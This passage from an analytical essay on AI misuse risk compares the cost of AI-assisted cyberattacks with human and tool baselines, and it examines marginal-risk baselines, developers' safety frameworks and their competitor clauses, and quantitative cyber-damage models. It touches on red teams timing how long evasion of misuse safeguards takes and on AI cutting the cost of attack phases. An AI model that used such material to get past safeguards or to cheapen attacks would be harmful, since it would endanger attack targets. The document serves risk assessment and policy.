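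Evaluators can commit the money in stages. Dymock, Marsh and colleagues (2026), in *A Pragmatic Bayesian Adaptive Trial Design Based on the Value of Information*, propose recalculating the value of continuing a clinical trial at each interim stage, and stopping when the next batch of data is expected to cost more than it is worth. As a quick check, they use the value of perfect information, because no real study can be worth more than that. In the 90% row, perfect information is worth only $30,000, which rules out the $50,000 test.

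The same methods can show which input to study. A budget of $50,000 would buy about 13,000 more runs at $3.81 each, or pay 25 professional testers the $2,000 fee from the ARTEMIS study. If the success rate is already known to within a factor of four and nobody has measured the human cost, paying the testers is probably the better use of the money.

### Prices that keep moving

A test result also loses value as prices change. Irregular warns that a challenge that costs $500 to solve today might cost $50 in a year, and suggests running benchmarks again or reporting token counts beside dollar costs. The two suggestions address different parts of the change, as the formula shows:

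cost per success = tokens per run × price per token ÷ success rate

Suppose a run uses 2 million tokens at $5 per million and succeeds 5% of the time, so a success costs $200. A year later, a newer model uses 1 million tokens at $2 per million and succeeds 10% of the time, so a success costs $20. Updating only the price in the old calculation would give an estimate of $80. The rest of the fall comes from the newer model using fewer tokens and succeeding more often, which only a new test would show. Dollar figures therefore need a date and a model version.

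Xint, which benefits when customers believe that attacks are getting cheaper, documented that the cost of finding the same V8 flaw fell from $43 in July to $4.24 in September. The September run took 13 minutes. The best model available eight months before that ran for 25 hours, at a cost of $350, and didn't find the flaw.

The size of the fall is less certain than those prices suggest. If each model made only one attempt and succeeded, the 95% interval for cost per success would run from $43 to about $1,700 for the earlier model and from $4 to about $170 for the later one, so the tenfold difference could be partly luck. Twenty more attempts with the later model, at $4.24 each, would cost $85 and narrow its interval considerably.

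Cost forecasts should use several rates of decline. If costs fall tenfold a year, an attack that costs $5,000 today will cost $500 in one year. If they fall threefold a year, it will take about two years to reach that price.

Human costs also change, and they usually rise. *The impact of inflation on incremental costs in HTA* (Large, Trim and colleagues, 2026) modelled three cancer treatments whose prices stayed fixed. Because the treatments extended life, patients used more NHS care, and the rising cost of that care alone increased the cost per QALY by roughly 30% to 45% between 2000 and 2030. Pfizer funded the work and employs three of its six authors, and drug companies gain if such results persuade NICE to raise its threshold.

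Triage of AI findings is a similar background cost. If a finding costs $100 in tokens and $400 in expert triage, a 90% fall in token prices and a 5% rise in wages reduce the total only from $500 to $430.

### Evidence that goes out of date

NICE faces the problem of changing AI when it assesses AI products for hospitals. *Frontier artificial intelligence and health technology assessment* (Hill, Pulsford and colleagues, 2026), by a University of Sheffield group that advises NICE, describes what it calls evidence decay. A sound study may no longer apply after the supplier updates the model, its instructions, its data sources or its safety controls. These updates can change how a product behaves even when its name and version number stay the same.

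They recommend tying each decision to a particular version, configuration and use, and agreeing in advance which changes will trigger a review. For example, a product that drafts notes for a doctor to sign would need a new review if it started making referrals by itself. Evaluators of dangerous capabilities could set similar triggers, such as a new agent, a halving of the price, the removal of a safeguard or success on a previously unsolved task.

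The triggers are difficult to set because strict ones may encourage suppliers to make changes quietly, while loose ones let important changes go unreviewed. Someone also has to be responsible for acting on them. NICE used to promise in its guidance to carry out a review after a set period, but according to Hill and colleagues, those reviews were relatively rare.

Hill and colleagues want economic analyses to cover the costs of updates, monitoring and changing use under several plausible scenarios, but they state that they are not asking NICE to model expected price changes. NICE can leave future prices out because it can reconsider a recommendation when the price changes. Similarly, a developer that runs a model on its own servers can tighten safeguards as attacks become cheaper. But a developer that publishes a model's weights can't recall the copies, so its evaluation has to consider what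 an attack will cost for as long as people are likely to use those copies.

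## Choosing the counterfactual

A new AI model may save an attacker tens of thousands of dollars or almost nothing, depending on what the attacker would have used instead. Researchers have so far mostly compared AI with people and conventional tools. Studies of how much AI helps people with hacking or weapons typically compare AI with web search, according to *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025). GovAI lists other possible baselines, including the world at an earlier date, the developer's own previous model and a competitor's model.

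The next table extends the earlier hypothetical example, in which an AI agent finds nine flaws for $5,000. The attacker values each flaw at $10,000, so the agent's net benefit is $85,000. The figures for web search and the two other AI models are also invented.

| Comparator | Cost | Findings | Net benefit | New agent's advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doing nothing | $0 | 0 | $0 | $85,000 |
| Web search for published flaws | $500 | 1 | $9,500 | $75,500 |
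| Fuzzer | $2,000 | 4 | $38,000 | $47,000 |
| Human team | $30,000 | 10 | $70,000 | $15,000 |
| Developer's last model | $6,000 | 8 | $74,000 | $11,000 |
| Competitor's model | $5,500 | 9 | $84,500 | $500 |

The world of 2023 has no row in the table because each row is a single option, and that world is a set of them. If that year's AI added nothing, this attacker would have hired the human team, and the new agent's advantage is $15,000. If the attacker can already use the competitor's model, the advantage is $500. Both figures are correct. The first measures how much AI as a whole has changed the attacker's costs since 2023, and the second measures how much this one release changes them.

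### NICE's rule for comparators

Drug companies benefit when their drugs are compared with weak alternatives. Suppose a new drug costs £20,000 and adds one QALY compared with no treatment, while an older drug costs £5,000 and adds 0.8. Compared with no treatment, the new drug costs £20,000 per QALY, which is below NICE's threshold range. Compared with the older drug, it costs £15,000 more for another 0.2 QALYs, or £75,000 per QALY, far above the range.

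An AI developer that wants to release a model has an interest in choosing a strong comparator, because that makes the model seem to add less dangerous capability. The comparator that best supports the developer's case is often a rival's latest product.

NICE limits the choice of comparators to established practice in the NHS. It first lists every possible candidate, including drugs that doctors routinely prescribe for a condition they aren't approved to treat. It excludes drugs that it has recommended only under managed access, which provisionally gives patients a drug while the NHS collects more evidence. If a long time passes before the evaluation starts, NICE may update the list.

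Under NICE's rule, the comparator for an AI model would be whatever a given kind of attacker actually uses. In 2023 that mostly meant people and conventional tools. Once attackers routinely use AI models, those models become the comparator, so the rule leads to a post-AI baseline after a delay. A rival's model released last week wouldn't count, because few attackers have adopted it yet.

A rule for choosing the counterfactual doesn't guarantee that analysts explain their choice. *Problem Structuring in Economic Evaluation* finds that health economics reports often don't discuss in detail which options they compare.

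### Ten small steps

Alaga and Chen (2025), in *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting*, reviewed developers' safety policies and found that they did not consistently specify whether they used a pre-AI or post-AI baseline. A pre-AI baseline might be 2023-level technology, while a post-AI baseline includes the most risk-enabling models already available. Alaga and Chen warn that with a post-AI baseline, each model may look safe enough while the cumulative risk becomes unacceptable.

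Suppose an attack costs $10,000 without AI, and each of ten successive models cuts that cost by 10%. After the tenth model, the attack costs $10,000 × 0.9¹⁰, or about $3,487.

| Model | Cost of the attack | Saving over the previous option | Saving over the pre-AI cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $9,000 | $1,000 (10%) | 10% |
| 3 | $7,290 | $810 (10%) | 27% |
| 5 | $5,905 | $656 (10%) | 41% |
| 7 | $4,783 | $531 (10%) | 52% |
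| 10 | $3,487 | $387 (10%) | 65% |

Suppose an attack costs $10,000 without AI, and each new model cuts that cost by 10% from the model before. A developer that adds safeguards only when a model cuts the cost by at least a quarter would never add them if it compared each model with the previous one. If it compared each model with the pre-AI cost, it would add them at the third model, when the total cut reaches 27%. The saving in dollars also shrinks with each model, although a later saving may matter more. The seventh model saves only $531 over the sixth, but it lowers the cost to $4,783, so it is the first that brings the attack within reach of someone with $5,000.

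The Frontier Model Forum's *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025) calls this "risk creep". The forum adds that an irresponsible developer could shift the baseline for everyone by releasing a risky model. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* warns of exponential growth in risk and specifically rejects judging each open-weight release against the developer's previous one.

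The improvement from one model to the next is sometimes too large to go unnoticed. On the British institute's Zero Energy network, the median cost of an attack fell by 61% between GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra. The ratchet is a greater danger when developers release models often and each is only slightly better than the last.

NICE's comparator also moves, but splitting an advance into small steps doesn't help it pass, because NICE tests a ratio. A drug that costs £100,000 for two extra QALYs costs £50,000 per QALY and fails. If the company launched ten successive versions, each adding 0.2 QALYs for another £10,000, each would have the same ratio and also fail. A developer that asks whether a model makes attacks much cheaper is instead testing the size of the step, so any advance can pass if the steps are small enough.

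European transport regulation uses a principle called GAMAB, from the French for "globally at least as good", which requires that a new system be no more dangerous than the existing state of the art. Because the rule allows no increase in risk, the baseline can move only towards greater safety. A policy that tolerates a small increase each time allows the baseline risk to rise with successive systems.

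### What developers' frameworks allow

In October 2025 GovAI found that at least six of the 13 organisations with published safety frameworks referred, explicitly or implicitly, to risk relative to competitors' models. The table uses the version of each framework that GovAI reviewed, except for Anthropic's, where it uses the current version.

| Developer | Version | Comparator |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | July 2026 | The best AI models of 2023, for one weapons threshold; other developers' models, in some decisions to proceed |
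| OpenAI | April 2025 | A competitor's dangerous model without comparable safeguards |
| Google DeepMind | September 2025 | Publicly available models with weaker security |
| Meta | February 2025 | A world without this particular model |
| Microsoft | February 2025 | Available tools and information, including open-weight models |
| Amazon | February 2025 | Public research and existing tools, such as internet search |

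Developers may use different comparators to decide whether a model is dangerous and how strongly to protect it. For example, OpenAI defined one danger threshold by the help a model gives beyond a baseline of tools, according to *Quantitative AI Risk Assessment*, but its clause on competitors concerns safeguards. That clause allows OpenAI to reduce its safeguards only if it rigorously confirms what the competitor has done, judges that the reduction won't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, announces the reduction, and stays more protective than the competitor.

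OpenAI may not keep the clause. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, August 2026) reported that the company was rewriting the framework. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in late September, describes a framework for its newer safety practices as still in progress.

In 2025, Google DeepMind loosened its condition for adjusting a model's security. In February, it could do so if the model was not meaningfully different in capability from widely available models that "have not demonstrably caused or contributed to severe risks". By September, the other models only had to be public and less secure. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) criticises the later version for letting comparisons with competitors justify deployment.

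Meta's definition is the most permissive if taken literally. A model reaches the critical threshold only if a catastrophic scenario "would not occur without this particular model". If two equally dangerous models exist, each could enable the scenario without the other, so neither reaches the threshold. GovAI notes that it is unclear how Meta applies the definition in practice.

Anthropic has changed its position the most. Its first policy, in 2023, allowed it to loosen restrictions because of a competitor only in an "extreme emergency" and in consultation with governments. From October 2024, it could do so if a competitor passed a danger threshold without equivalent protection. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) goes further by separating what the company will do regardless of others from what it recommends for the whole industry but won't promise to do alone. Anthropic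 (2026) still listed this version as current on December 2.

Under the new policy, Anthropic must also acknowledge when a model poses a significant absolute risk, even if its own contribution is small. If it relies partly on marginal risk to justify going ahead while the industry-wide risk is high, it must publish what it knows about competitors' models and explain how that affected the decision. If marginal risk is a major factor in the decision, the company's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve the risk report. Anthropic also promises that if it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have a highly capable model, it will delay its own until it can make a strong case for safety.

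Holden Karnofsky of Anthropic, giving his personal view in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, points out that the policy always included a warning that key commitments might change if other developers didn't adopt similar ones. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* argues that being honest about such constraints is better than making commitments a company won't keep, but warns that other companies may use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments.

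### Whether one developer's safeguards matter

Anthropic explains the change as a response to a collective action problem. If one developer pauses to add protections while others carry on, the developers with the weakest protections set the pace, and the careful one loses its ability to do safety research at the frontier. OpenAI similarly argued that a competitor's unprotected model would limit how far its own safeguards could reduce risk. GovAI suggests another, unstated reason: safeguards are expensive and slow down releases.

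If an attacker can get a finding from an unprotected model for $600, blocking them from getting it from another model for the same price changes nothing. GovAI identifies three conditions that this conclusion depends on.

- The attacker has to know that the unprotected model exists and is good enough.
- Switching to it has to be easy. Moving from a commercial service to an open-weight model, for example, may require hardware and skill.
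- Using both models together must not help. In the Echo comparison of three models, 100 of 121 distinct potential flaws appeared in only one model's results. Part of that was probably chance, but a second model at the same price could still give an attacker flaws that the first had missed.

The developer also has to judge the competitor's model correctly, which is hard from outside. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stricter protections in 2025, it had not yet determined whether even its own model had passed the relevant threshold. Competitors may keep some of their safeguards confidential, and a company under commercial pressure has a reason to underestimate those safeguards.

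The argument is even weaker for accidents. A model that gives harmful medical advice endangers its own users, so a second such model puts more people at risk even if the first is just as bad.

A different reply is that one developer's decisions affect what the others do. Amodei (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, calls this a "Race to the Top" in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. He says that when recruits tell other companies they chose Anthropic for a particular safety practice, those companies become more interested in it. Anthropic committed on its own to giving outside evaluators employee-like access, and a White House accord later advocated similar steps across the industry. Eadicicco (2026) reported on November 30, in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, that Anthropic had paused the general release of new advanced models.

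Amodei has a stake in this account, and the accord might have recommended outside evaluators anyway. But if he is even partly right, a competitor's current model is an unreliable baseline, because the competitor's next model depends on what the developer does now. Companies can also influence each other to be less careful. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) warns that if companies count the risk they expect from competitors, each may behave recklessly partly because it expects the others to.

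### Krueger's objection

The AI researcher David Krueger rejects the concept of marginal risk altogether in *marginal risk is bs*. He imagines a laboratory whose poor security creates a 1% chance each month of starting a pandemic, and argues that this would not be acceptable just because another laboratory was equally careless. He calls marginal-risk reasoning an excuse that undermines cooperation, because developers should be agreeing not to build systems with unacceptable risks.

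People in biosecurity do sometimes use the reasoning that Krueger rejects. GovAI notes that if several laboratories already work with a virus, people may consider the added risk from one more laboratory fairly low. But those laboratories work under strict oversight, which AI development lacks.

Krueger also objects on practical grounds that a developer can keep each increase in risk small by taking smaller steps at the same overall pace, and that ten developers each adding 1% a month together add about 10% a month. He argues that with only three to ten leading developers, each one's share of the total risk should be at least a tenth, which is too much if that risk includes human extinction.

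A commenter showed that the last argument doesn't follow. Suppose each of three developers has an 80% chance of building an AI powerful enough to kill everyone, and the first to succeed has a 10% chance of having made it safe. The chance of disaster is (1 − 0.2³) × 0.9, or 89.28%. With two developers it would be 86.4%, so the third adds 2.88 percentage points rather than a third of the total. Krueger accepted the correction and added that risks from similar technology are also correlated, which lowers the marginal figure further. But he noted that more developers mean more competition, which may encourage risk-taking.

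The corrected calculation can support Krueger's side of the argument. Each of the three developers adds 2.88 points, given the other two. Those shares total 8.64 points, which leaves more than 80 of the 89 points attributed to no developer. Each figure accurately measures the effect of one developer withdrawing alone, but not the effect of all three withdrawing.

Courts have faced the same problem. GovAI gives the example of a worker who develops cancer after working at five asbestos mines, when exposure at any two would have been enough to cause it. Avoiding any one mine would not have prevented the cancer, yet some legal systems would hold all five liable.

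Another commenter replied that people at AI companies justify their work by the belief that they improve the odds of a good outcome, rather than by its small marginal risk. Krueger answered that he was criticizing the concept's place in policy, not anyone's personal reasons.

A more practical defence is that absolute risk is often impossible to calculate. Chen, Ma and colleagues (2025) propose in *MARIA* that an AI system be compared with the process it would replace when nobody can establish how often either gets the right answer. This works for a replacement because the old process stops when the new one starts. But attackers can keep every earlier model and tool when a new one appears, so showing that the new one is only slightly more dangerous than the last doesn't show that the total risk is acceptable.

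Krueger's objection is strongest against using the marginal figure to justify a release. The figure is still useful for predicting what one release will change, and a developer that ignored it could spend heavily on safeguards that attackers avoid.

### How a pre-AI baseline ages

A fixed baseline avoids the ratchet, but the evidence for it goes out of date. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) uses a fixed baseline for attacks ranging from phishing to state espionage. It estimates the risk first with no significant use of AI, then with every attacker in the scenario using AI fully. For such estimates, *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) relies on historical base rates, incident reports, case studies and expert review. Once most attackers use AI, new incidents can't easily replace the aging records of attacks without it.

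Unaided experts are also becoming harder to find. In the university hacking contest that Tang and colleagues studied, 41 of the 95 contestants already had an AI assistant. Researchers can forbid AI during a test, but experts who normally work with it may perform worse without it than their counterparts did in 2023, which would make the new model look better.

The software being tested changes over time, as do the testers. Suppose a human team could find ten flaws in a program for $30,000 in 2023, and defenders have since used AI to find and fix nine of them. The same team would now spend $30,000 to find the one that remains. An evaluator could report the cost per flaw without AI as either $3,000 or $30,000, depending on whether the baseline is the world of 2023 or today's world without AI for the attacker.

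Evaluators could keep the comparison fixed by saving an old copy of the program and the human results on it. But once the flaws are public, newer models may have learned them in training, which would make the copy less useful for testing whether AI can discover them.

Anthropic's 2023 baseline isn't strictly pre-AI, because it includes the best AI models of that year. Fang and colleagues found that GPT-4, released in March 2023, could exploit 13 of 15 known flaws when given their descriptions.

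When Anthropic defined its threshold for automated research, it had to choose whether to compare the speed of AI progress with the past or with a world without AI. One way to cross the threshold is for AI progress to double in speed, plausibly because of automation. In July 2026 the company clarified that steady or slowing progress would not count, even if progress would have been dramatically slower without AI tools. If human-driven progress would have halved and AI made up the difference, a comparison with the past would show no change, while a comparison with a world without AI would show a doubling. Anthropic chose to compare with the past because it wants to detect runaway acceleration, but an evaluator who wants to know how much AI contributes needs to compare with a world without AI.

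The Frontier Model Forum adds that a fixed standard could handicap careful developers, and that threats change for reasons unrelated to AI. Above all, a pre-AI figure can't measure the effect of withholding one model. In the first table, the agent saves the attacker the equivalent of $15,000 compared with the human team, but if its developer withheld it, the attacker would use the competitor's model and lose only $500 of that saving.

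### Reporting both figures

The right comparator depends on who is deciding and what they can change. A single developer can withhold or restrict only its own model, so it needs the post-AI figure to predict the effect of doing so. A government that can set rules for all developers needs the pre-AI figure, because its rules could affect the competitor's model too.

Alaga and Chen ask developers to state which baseline they use, to be more open about the factors behind the risk, and to prepare to reduce total risk before it becomes unacceptable. Publishing both figures would help with all three. Once an evaluator has a pre-AI cost, this takes little extra work because both comparisons use the new model's results.

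If every developer tested the same attack, readers could also check the two series against each other. In the ratchet example, the savings from all ten steps, including the five that the table leaves out, add up to $6,513, which is the difference between the pre-AI cost and the cost with the tenth model. When each developer uses its own test, readers can't add up the steps, and only a direct comparison with the pre-AI cost gives the total.

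A post-AI comparator has to be something attackers can use. A competitor's model with strong safeguards may be just as capable, but an attacker has to spend resources getting around them and may lose access at any time. An open-weight model has neither problem, so releasing one can add a lot to what attackers can do, even when closed models are better. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) recommends the most intensive testing for open releases that exceed the closed frontier. This is sensible, but an open model slightly behind that frontier could still be the first model at its level of capability that attackers can use freely.

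If a report gives both figures, a developer could still advertise the $500 and a critic the $15,000, but each could point to the figure the other left out, which isn't possible now. According to the same framework, most evaluations of open models still don't systematically compare the models with existing tools and proprietary models. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) contrasts the shifting baselines of AI developers with the practice of mature industries, which mostly judge the risk left after safeguards against a fixed criterion. Two cost figures can't replace such a criterion, because someone still has to decide how cheap an attack can be allowed to become.

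### Experts who are not for hire

All the human costs so far apply only if the attacker can find an expert willing to do the work. A company can hire a penetration tester for $60 an hour plus overheads. A criminal who offers the same wage may find no one willing to do the work, and a terrorist may not find anyone at any price.

Raising the assumed wage only partly corrects for this. Suppose that each expert a terrorist approaches has a 5% chance of agreeing, a 10% chance of going to the police and an 85% chance of simply declining. If the terrorist keeps asking until someone either agrees or goes to the police, there is a two in three chance that it ends with the police. A market wage doesn't include that risk, so using one understates how much an AI model adds for someone who could not have safely hired an expert.

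For an actor who can't hire the team in the first table, the best non-AI alternative is the fuzzer, and the agent's advantage rises from $15,000 to $47,000. If the actor can neither operate a fuzzer nor search effectively for published flaws, the comparator is to do nothing, and the advantage is $85,000. NICE allows for a similar case in its guidance on health technology other than medicines, where the comparator can be "no activity" if current practice is to do nothing.

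A model crosses Anthropic's threshold for new chemical and biological weapons if a well-resourced team could use the model for work that would otherwise require recruiting one of a small number of world-leading specialists, perhaps hundreds in all. Anthropic has in mind a team with millions of dollars, so the barrier is a shortage of specialists rather than money. For automated research, Anthropic uses a cost test. Models count as a full substitute for its research staff if they can do the work at up to five times what the staff cost. An attacker who can't recruit the staff at all might accept a much higher multiple.

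Some skills are scarcer than others. The cyber scenarios in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* include criminals who buy stolen login details. These criminals don't need to hire an expert to find a security flaw, so the price of the login details may be the right comparator. An intelligence agency already employs experts, so their salaries are a reasonable measure of the cost, provided they have time to spare.

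### A result that experts had not produced

Sometimes people have already tried the non-AI alternative and found nothing. HAWK was a candidate US standard for digital signatures that quantum computers could not forge, and it had survived two years of expert review. In July 2026, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* described an attack that effectively halves HAWK's key strength. Claude Mythos Preview, working with one researcher, found the attack in 60 hours for about $100,000 in usage costs.

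The review had already taken place, so its cost cancels out, as the cost of the earlier fuzzing did for Revelio. The incremental cost of the attack over that review is about $100,000, plus the researcher's time. The average and incremental costs are the same here because the review found no such attack.

Experts might still have found the attack. The fair comparison is with another $100,000 of expert work, whose results nobody knows. The rule of three gives a rough estimate. If the reviewers had spent 10,000 hours at $60 an hour without finding a comparable attack, the lowest plausible cost of finding one that way would be a third of $600,000, or $200,000. With 2,000 hours it would be $40,000, less than the AI search cost. The two costs are equal at 5,000 hours, so even a rough record of the time reviewers spent on HAWK would be enough to tell which method was more likely to be cheaper. The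 calculation assumes that every hour of review had the same chance of success, which overstates the experts' chances if they had already tried their best ideas.

The $100,000 figure may also be too low. If Anthropic tried the same approach on other schemes and found nothing, the cost of those searches counts toward the total for someone who wants to break some cryptographic scheme, no matter which, but not for someone who wants to break HAWK in particular.

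The HAWK attack also can't show what a criminal with $100,000 and no cryptographer could have done, because a researcher worked with the model throughout.

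## From cheaper findings to more harm: risk models and observed attacks

In the hypothetical comparison of a human team and an AI agent, AI cut the cost of finding each additional software flaw from $4,667 to $600. A drop that large could increase the damage from cyberattacks sharply or hardly at all, depending on what share of an attack's cost is spent finding flaws, how many more people attack at the lower price, and how quickly defenders fix the flaws that either side finds.

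### How much of an attack's cost AI could remove

In *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI*, Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) argue that AI's main danger in cyberattacks is a steep fall in the cost of stages that used to be slow, expensive or difficult. They suggest tracking this cost by pricing a "basket" of typical attacks again as AI improves, much as statisticians track inflation with a basket of goods.

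To fill the basket, they analysed more than 12,000 instances of people trying to use AI in cyberattacks and chose seven kinds of attack:

- phishing
- malware
- denial of service
- man-in-the-middle attacks, which intercept traffic between two parties
- SQL injection, which slips commands into a website's database
- zero-day attacks
- cross-site scripting, which plants code in a web page for visitors' browsers to run

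One proposed framework divides each attack into phases and calls a phase a bottleneck if it takes at least 10% of the attack's total resources. Evaluators would then test how much AI cuts the cost of each bottleneck, compared with people and non-AI tools, and combine the results into a "cost differential score".

The human baseline is the most developed part of this plan. Ten offensive security experts at Google estimated what it would take a Google expert of median skill to repeat 13 well-known attacks, including Stuxnet and SolarWinds, without AI. Rodriguez and colleagues converted the estimated days of work into dollars at $500,000 a year.

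| Phase | Average share of resources | Attacks in which it was a bottleneck | Average cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weaponisation (preparing the attack tools) | 35.9% | 9 of 13 | $206,700 |
| Reconnaissance (studying the target) | 19.2% | 7 | $44,800 |
| Actions on objectives (such as stealing data) | 17.6% | 5 | $525,000 |
| Exploitation | 9.8% | 4 | $19,300 |
| Delivery | 8.3% | 4 | $15,800 |
| Command and control | 6.4% | 3 | $17,300 |
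| Installation | 3.2% | 2 | $8,300 |

The dollar figures are fragile. Without SolarWinds, the average cost of actions on objectives drops from $525,000 to $16,500, and their share drops from 17.6% to 11%. For six of the 13 attacks, only one expert made an estimate, which a second reviewed. The figures also assume Google salaries, which few criminals pay. A lower wage would change the shares much less than the dollar amounts.

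The shares limit how much cheaper AI can make a whole attack by improving one part of it:

fall in total cost = sum over all phases of (share of the phase × fall in the cost of that phase)

If AI made weaponisation free, the average attack would still cost 64% as much as before. AI would have to cut the cost of both weaponisation and reconnaissance by about 91% to halve the total. Some attacks, such as phishing, don't depend on finding flaws. The bottlenecks in phishing are learning about the victim, making a malicious link or attachment, and delivering it.

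Rodriguez and colleagues measured much less on the AI side. They tested Gemini 2.0 Flash on 50 unpublished hacking challenges, allowing 30 commands for each. The model solved 11, including one of the 12 hard ones. It succeeded 40% of the time on skills such as avoiding detection, but only 6.25% of the time on exploiting vulnerabilities. They published a heatmap of potential savings by phase, but no numerical cost differential score. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* credits them with measuring how much AI reduces the cost of bottlenecks, but solve rates can't show that.

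Those solve rates are also out of date, since GPT-6.2 Astra can now take over a whole simulated corporate network. The human estimates should go out of date more slowly. An evaluator could compare them with current AI costs for each phase and calculate the missing score.

### When a halved cost adds attackers

The extra harm from making an attack cheaper depends partly on how many people the old cost had deterred. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum et al., 2025) offers a way to calculate this. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system's risk is acceptably low. This one covers novices with less than $30,000 who try to cause large-scale harm with help from an AI assistant, and it measures cost in time rather than money.

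The calculation combines two estimates. A "time-cost curve" gives the chance of success for someone who works on the attack for a given time. A "willingness to pay" distribution describes how long people will work before they stop. Together they give

expected harm per year = a × D × ∫ p(t) f(t) dt

Here a is the number of attempts per year, D is the damage from a successful attempt, p(t) is the chance of success after working for time t, and f(t) describes how many people stop at each time. The developer calculates the result with and without the AI assistant, and the difference is the assistant's contribution to the risk.

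Suppose 100 people a year attempt an attack that takes 20 weeks of work without AI and 10 weeks with it. Anyone who finishes the work has a 10% chance of causing $1 million of damage, and anyone who stops early fails. The table compares two possible populations of attackers.

| | Mostly casual attackers | Mostly persistent attackers |
|---|---|---|
| Would work 20 weeks or more | 5 | 5 |
| Would work 10 to 20 weeks | 1 | 60 |
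| Would stop before 10 weeks | 94 | 35 |
| Expected harm without AI | $500,000 | $500,000 |
| Expected harm with AI | $600,000 | $6.5 million |

Halving the cost raises the harm from the casual attackers by 20% and the harm from the persistent ones 13-fold. An evaluator could not predict the increase from the two costs alone, or from the harm before AI alone, because it depends on how many people have a limit between the new cost and the old one.

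A small rise in attacks after one drop in the time required also doesn't reliably predict the effect of the next drop. If most of the 94 casual attackers would work for up to six weeks, halving the time again, to five weeks, would bring in nearly all of them at once.

Safeguards do the opposite and make an attack take longer. Clymer and colleagues propose paying a red team to try to get past the safeguards and recording how long each harmful request takes. If evasion adds six weeks, the attack takes 16 weeks instead of 10. Assuming the 60 people in the middle group are spread evenly between 10 and 20 weeks, 24 of them would still work long enough to finish. Expected harm would then be $2.9 million instead of $6.5 million.

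The same reasoning applies to money. The acceptability curve discussed earlier estimates the chance that AI is the better buy at a given budget, but a forecast of harm also needs the number of attackers at each budget. Nobody has surveyed attackers, so Clymer and colleagues rely on expert judgement for this distribution. They call their calculation a toy model with highly uncertain parameters.

They also hold the number of attempts fixed, and count an attempt only if someone works on it for more than two weeks. The calculation therefore leaves out people who would never have started without AI, although a lower cost may affect them most.

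### SaferAI's risk model

Researchers at SaferAI and several other organisations let the number of attackers change. In *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, they calculate the damage from each kind of attack as

annual damage = attackers × attempts per attacker per year × chance of success × damage per success

Because the factors multiply, small increases in each can produce a large increase in total damage. For example, 100 groups that each make 10 attempts a year, with a 5% chance of success and $200,000 of damage per success, cause $10 million of damage a year. If AI raises all four factors by 20%, the damage more than doubles, to $20.7 million.

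The researchers modelled nine scenarios. They estimated how each factor would change from their pre-AI baseline if attackers had an AI system that could solve a particular task from BountyBench or from Cybench, a set of 40 hacking challenges. Linking the estimates to benchmark tasks lets them update the forecast when a new model solves harder tasks.

Nine of the 43 cybersecurity experts the researchers approached agreed to make these estimates. For every factor, each expert gave a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the true value lay between those two. The experts then discussed their reasoning and revised their answers. They covered only one scenario, ransomware attacks on small companies, because it could require 50 sets of estimates from each person. For the other eight scenarios, the researchers prompted Claude Sonnet 4.5 to answer as five imaginary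 experts, and one human expert checked the results.

A Monte Carlo simulation turns the estimates into a forecast through repeated random draws, as in probabilistic sensitivity analysis. Each draw uses one randomly chosen expert's ranges, so the forecast includes both each expert's uncertainty and the disagreement between experts.

Expected damage rose in seven of the nine scenarios with the best AI of October 2025, most in amateur phishing. It rose further with AI that could solve every task in both benchmarks. None of the four factors drove the increase across all scenarios, so lower costs for finding flaws would be only one of several ways AI could add harm.

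Expected damage fell in the other two scenarios, state espionage and ransomware attacks on large companies. Claude's stated reasons were that AI tools might mislead skilled attackers or slow them down, but part of the fall may come from how the estimates were averaged. Where a quantity has no natural upper limit, the simulation uses a distribution with the mean

mean = (lowest + 4 × most likely + highest) ÷ 6

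Suppose the estimate without AI is 5 to 75 successful attacks, most likely 10, which gives a mean of 20. If Claude's estimate with AI is 8 to 16, most likely 12, the mean is 12. The most likely number rises, but the mean falls by 40% because the new range leaves out the rare bad years. The researchers found that Claude often gave narrower, more symmetric ranges than the baseline in these scenarios.

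Human experts and Claude both estimated the ransomware scenario, and the gap between their results shows how uncertain the totals are. The experts' estimates implied a much larger rise in damage than Claude's did, in places more than ten times as large. Claude's probabilities were within 6% of the experts' on average, but its estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers, were up to 70% lower. There is no record of real damage to show whose estimates were closer. If the experts were right, the eight scenarios that rely on Claude's estimates may greatly understate the risk.

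The experts also disagreed far more about quantities than about probabilities, partly because a probability can't exceed 100%. Their disagreement about quantities grew with the difficulty of the benchmark task. Some answers were also odd, such as one expert's estimate with AI that was a third of the baseline without it. Another expert gave the same estimate for one factor at every level of task difficulty.

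Cost data could narrow some of this disagreement. The experts had to infer the number of attackers and the number of attempts from benchmark tasks, and both depend on what an attack costs. SaferAI's researchers emphasised likelihood over cost because they consider it a more universal measure across kinds of risk. But cyberattacks have prices, and an expert who knew that the price of an attack had fallen from $10,000 to $500 could estimate more reliably how many more groups can afford it.

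The forecast also leaves out how defenders would respond and assumes attackers have full access to what the AI can do. Both choices raise the estimated damage, while Claude's caution may lower it. The researchers advise against using the exact numbers for decisions.

### Breaches and exploited flaws

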